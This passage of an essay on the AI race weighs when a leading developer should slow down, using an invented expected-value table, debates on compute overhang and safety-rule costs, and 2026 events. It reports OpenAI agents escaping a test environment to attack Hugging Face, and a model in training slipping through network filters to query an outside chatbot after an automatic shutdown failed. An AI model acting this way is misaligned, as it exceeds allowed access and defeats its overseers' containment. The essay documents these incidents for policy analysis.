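Even a country that could disarm its rivals might decide not to. It would have to accept some risk of retaliation, kill large numbers of people, and then find a way to govern or control the survivors. Like Kokotajlo's critic, Winter-Levy cites the American defeat in Afghanistan, and he adds Vietnam. Those wars show that running another country is hard, but they are less informative about a leading country that only wants to stop its rivals from building superintelligence.

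The lead a country needs also depends on how much it is willing to lose. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the essay's author says that a democratic America wouldn't attack China unless it was almost certain to avoid a catastrophic response. A dictator who cared less about civilians might accept worse odds. Another commenter argues that an AI might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side, since it could restore itself from surviving copies. A lead could therefore be decisive for a misaligned AI even if no human government would dare to use it.

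Better technology may also make governments more willing to attack. Pimpale thinks that very accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons could cut the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, a number that governments have accepted in other wars. A cyberattack that disabled missiles without killing anyone would meet even less moral resistance. The leading state might never have to attack, because it could make one small demand after another, each too minor to justify a nuclear war, until its rival had lost most of its independence.

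Rivals can observe a country's weapons more easily than its intentions, and those intentions may change with the next government. A country leading the race could therefore provoke an attack by becoming able to dominate its rivals, even if it never meant to do so. Ferguson thinks China faces this problem now. Xi Jinping may consider acting first unless he has great faith in American self-restraint.

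## When slowing down is irrelevant, harmful or useful

A country or company that is ahead can also slow down, which may give it time to build a safer system but may let a rival overtake it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long the lead is, how bad coming second would be, and how much safer the extra time would make the leader's AI.

### Four cases

A simple comparison shows how these questions fit together. It is only an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. Count a safe success by the leader as 1, a safe success by its rival as v, and a catastrophe as 0. If the leader builds now, its risk of catastrophe is p₀, so the expected value is

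1 − p₀

If the leader delays, its own risk becomes p₁. There is also a chance q that the rival overtakes it and builds first, with a risk of r. The expected value of delaying is

(1 − q)(1 − p₁) + qv(1 − r)

Here are four cases in which the rival has a 30% chance of overtaking (q = 0.3):

| Case | v | p₀ | p₁ | r | Build now | Delay | Delaying is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Irrelevant |
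| Permanent lead, alignment is easy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | Harmful |
| Permanent lead, delay lowers a high risk | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.29 | Useful |
| Catastrophe is likely regardless | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Nearly irrelevant |

If the lead is temporary, coming second does no harm because everyone soon has the same technology. If the delay also cut the leader's risk from 5% to 2%, it would be slightly useful, with a value of 0.97. The formula leaves out what people lose by waiting for the benefits of AI. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

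When alignment is easy and the lead is permanent, the delay halves a risk that was already small but brings a 30% chance of losing most of what the leader cares about. Even a delay that removed all of the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe would be worth only 0.75, compared with 0.90 for building now. If the rival's risk equals the leader's risk without a delay, and q and v stay the same, a delay can be worthwhile only if that risk is above about 26%.

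When the risk is high and more time would reduce it, the leader should accept a considerable chance of being overtaken. For example, building now might have only a 10% chance of success, while delaying gives the leader a 70% chance of staying ahead and, if it does, a 40% chance of success.

If catastrophe is likely whatever anyone does, the formula implies that delaying makes things slightly worse, because the rival might win in the unlikely case that things go well. But the formula includes only the final outcome, and most people would be glad of another year before a disaster that was coming anyway.

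Scott Alexander's 2023 essay roughly covers the top and bottom rows, in which AI is either an ordinary technology or beyond anyone's control. People who want to race usually have the second row in mind, and people who want a pause have the third, so they could agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about what to do.

The formula also counts only the risk taken by whoever builds the technology first. That is reasonable if the winner stops everyone else from building it. If the lead is temporary, both sides eventually build it, so the world faces both sides' risks whoever goes first. A careless rival is then a poor reason to hurry, unless the leader could use its own AI to protect everyone from the rival's accidents.

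### Spending a lead on safety

The chance of being overtaken depends on how long the leader waits. If the delay is shorter than the lead, q is 0 and the value of delaying is 1 − p₁. The easy-alignment case then improves from 0.90 to 0.95, and the high-risk case from 0.10 to 0.40. In this comparison, a delay within the lead does no harm as long as it doesn't make the leader's AI more dangerous. This is why Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead to spend some of its lead on alignment.

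A leader seldom knows how long its lead is. Suppose its risk starts at 90% and falls by five points for each month of safety work. If it knew it was six months ahead, it could wait almost six months and have about a 40% chance of success. If it knew only that its lead was equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twelve months, it would do best to wait about five months, and its chance of success would be about 20%, half as high.

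A lead can last longer after the leader slows down if followers rely on copying, because they have less and less left to copy. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped completely. A leader whose rivals rely on copying may therefore be able to wait longer than the length of its lead, though this wouldn't help against a rival that makes its own discoveries.

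It also matters when the leader spends the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are much more informative, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, more careful operations, longer testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

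A slowdown of a year or two would last about as long as the whole American lead over China, by Alexander's estimate, and at least three times as long as the four months by which open-weight models trail. Amodei isn't proposing a complete stop, so the leader would lose less time than that. If it moved at half speed for two years, it would lose one year to a rival moving at full speed. That could still be more than its lead, which helps to explain why he wants tighter chip controls at the same time.

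### Whether waiting makes takeoff faster

A delay might also make AI more dangerous by making takeoff faster. Sam Altman has argued that the safest path is for AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow, partly because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that exists but that developers haven't yet used to train more capable AI.

If developers stopped all large training runs for two years while the number of AI chips doubled every year, they would restart with four times as many chips and could make a much bigger jump than usual. That jump would bring the dangers of a fast takeoff.

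*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post that presents Altman's case without fully endorsing it, adds two arguments. First, developers can coordinate more easily while there are only a few of them, all Western and mostly willing to talk about the risks. Second, a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and governments tend to regulate only after they see a problem. On this view, reaching AGI earlier can be worthwhile if it makes takeoff longer.

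The claim about coordination is less plausible now that several of the developers close to the front are Chinese. The claim about the value of time seems stronger, and it is similar to Amodei's reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023.

One reader of the post estimated that developers who pause for six months would lose about three months later on, assuming that better algorithms matter about as much as more hardware and that only hardware keeps improving during the pause. By this estimate, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Another reader guessed that it is worth ten times as much for alignment research, in which case the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty.

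A third reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. He imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and going faster lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, unused computing power matters a lot, and going faster raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Across the two worlds, the average chance of survival is 25% for going faster and 3% for going slower. These figures are guesses, and nearly all the difference comes from the assumed rise from 5% to 50%.

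The argument also assumes a fixed supply of chips. Advanced chips depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so governments that could agree to limit training could perhaps limit chip production too. Even without such limits, companies would probably buy fewer chips if they weren't allowed to train on them. A developer worried about unused computing power could also build less of it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, its largest training run yet.

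The buildup of computing power is therefore a good objection to a long halt on training that lets chip production continue, but a weak one to a pause of a few weeks or a pause by one company. A company that pauses alone can use its idle chips to serve customers while its competitors keep training.

### What safety rules would cost

Most proposed safety rules wouldn't stop anyone from training AI. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

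He estimated in November 2025 that the tests might cost a company $25 million, or about a thousandth of the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delays and extra staff would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and tracking where chips are, which safety advocates would probably ask for next.

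If America can train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% increase in America's costs reduces that advantage to about 9.8 times. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the 2% increase would shorten the lead by about three to six days. Selling advanced chips to China would shorten it far more.

He isn't even sure that safety rules would shorten the lead. Rules that stop an AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also make it harder for Chinese spies to hack in, and tracking where chips go would make them harder to smuggle. Modest rules now might prevent an accident that would lead to much stricter ones. He is more worried about laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year whether the AI they use discriminates. Such laws slow the use of AI, which is where China is most competitive.

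Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of these points in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, but he doesn't think anyone can measure how much rules slow a company down by adding up what it spends on complying with them. Facebook has about 2,000 people in its legal department, or 2.5% of its staff, and he thinks they slow the company down by much more than 2.5%. Engineers have to wait for approvals, and ambitious young researchers may prefer to work somewhere with less paperwork. Rules also tend to accumulate, as they did in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in finance after 2008.

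A 2% increase in training costs would take a few days off the lead once, but rules that made American developers work 5% more slowly would shrink it by about 18 days every year, or six months after ten years, assuming that Chinese developers didn't slow down too. Krishnan doesn't estimate how much slower developers would be. Facebook's lawyers may also prevent mistakes that would have slowed the company down more. A commenter who knows many AI researchers doubts that safety rules would put them off, since many have chosen to work at Anthropic.

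Krishnan also questions whether China is content to follow. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said that he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government can redirect money quickly when it sees an opportunity. Krishnan says the answer depends on how fast takeoff is, how hard alignment is, how many developers are near the front, how much rules slow them down, and how soon China could catch up. Four possibilities for each of these five factors make 1,024 possible worlds. He says the loser of the race ends up like Europe, which is "not that bad", if AI turns out to be ordinary, but that losing is permanent if AI becomes godlike.

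He accepts that most of the rules proposed so far don't seem to do serious harm, so his disagreement with Alexander is mainly about future ones. Some evidence already suggests that stronger precautions cost more than 2%. OpenAI began to monitor its models much more closely after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing power at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. If all use of America's computing power required an extra 20% for monitoring, a tenfold advantage would fall to 8.3 times, a loss of about one to two months by Alexander's conversion. That is an upper limit, since OpenAI doesn't apply this monitoring to everything it runs.

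### The pauses of 2026

For years, companies promised to slow down if their AI became too dangerous. In 2026, some of them had to decide whether to slow down.

Anthropic was the first to weaken its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Transformer reported that the company replaced that pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the comparison above, in which a delay is safest when nobody can overtake. But if every company adopted the same rule, nobody would pause in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect developers to take the most risks.

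OpenAI had less choice about when to slow down. In July, a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks while it tightened security. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*.

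The next pause began after an incident on 20 September. During training, a model trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and used it to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI's own test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside.

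In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

The two training pauses add up to 25 days, about half of the seven weeks a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index, but only about a fifth of the four months by which the best open-weight models trail. OpenAI could therefore lose its place among American companies during a pause of this length without America coming close to losing its lead.

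It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's competitors gained from the pauses. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. If it hadn't paused, or had released GPT-6.1 Astra, it might have been ahead of Anthropic and Google in November, but the lead was already changing hands often before any of this. The pauses also covered only part of OpenAI's training. The company says its security work caused "great cost and delays" but doesn't give a total. Its competitors may have slowed down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission.

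These pauses are weak evidence about what a longer one would do. They were short, OpenAI could catch up on some of the work afterwards, and nobody was close to building superintelligence. If progress were 50 times faster, 25 days would bring more progress than three years at the ordinary rate.

### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

In a unilateral slowdown, one developer or country slows down while the others continue. In a joint slowdown, all the leading ones slow down, so none gains on the others. A single policy can be both. An American law that slowed every American developer equally would be joint for the developers but unilateral for the United States.

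Amodei's plan of September 2026 has one step for each level. A company can start by letting independent evaluators work inside it with about the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

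His November essay proposes a law with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still thinks stopping AI altogether is infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Altman agreed to let evaluators into OpenAI. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model is very different from slowing research, because while it can prevent criminals from misusing the model and competitors from distilling it, the company can still use the model to build the next one. The gap between public and secret models would grow, and people outside the company would have less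 warning of new capabilities.

An agreement among American companies to slow down may be easier than it sounds because few companies would have to join. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the AI commentator Alberto writes that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them, and that China is too far behind for a slower pace to endanger the West's lead. But competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

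A joint slowdown also depends on verification. If one side keeps its promise and the other secretly breaks it, the honest side has slowed down alone. We can use the comparison at the start of this section to work out how good verification has to be, with q now standing for the chance that the rival cheats undetected and overtakes. Slowing down is worthwhile only if q is below about 6.5% when alignment is easy, or below about 79% in the high-risk case. Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect inspections could be enough therefore holds for a government that thinks AI is very dangerous, but not for one that thinks alignment is easy.

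Evaluators inside a company can check much more than a satellite can. Amodei compares them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. They could easily tell whether a company had stopped a training run, but it would be much harder to tell whether it was keeping to a speed limit. If the law allowed progress at up to 1.5 times its earlier rate, for example, METR's estimate for Anthropic would be too uncertain to show whether Anthropic was exceeding the limit. Chip tracking could help governments enforce a limit on computing power instead, though better algorithms would gradually make that limit less effective.

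No evaluators have comparable access on behalf of both the United States and China, but the two countries have begun to talk. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November.

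On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that under the plans the two governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

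Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

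An alert channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and keeping people involved in military decisions might make an accidental war less likely. But it would be difficult to check whether a person had made a decision or just approved what an AI recommended. None of the announced agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and the American government still plans to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
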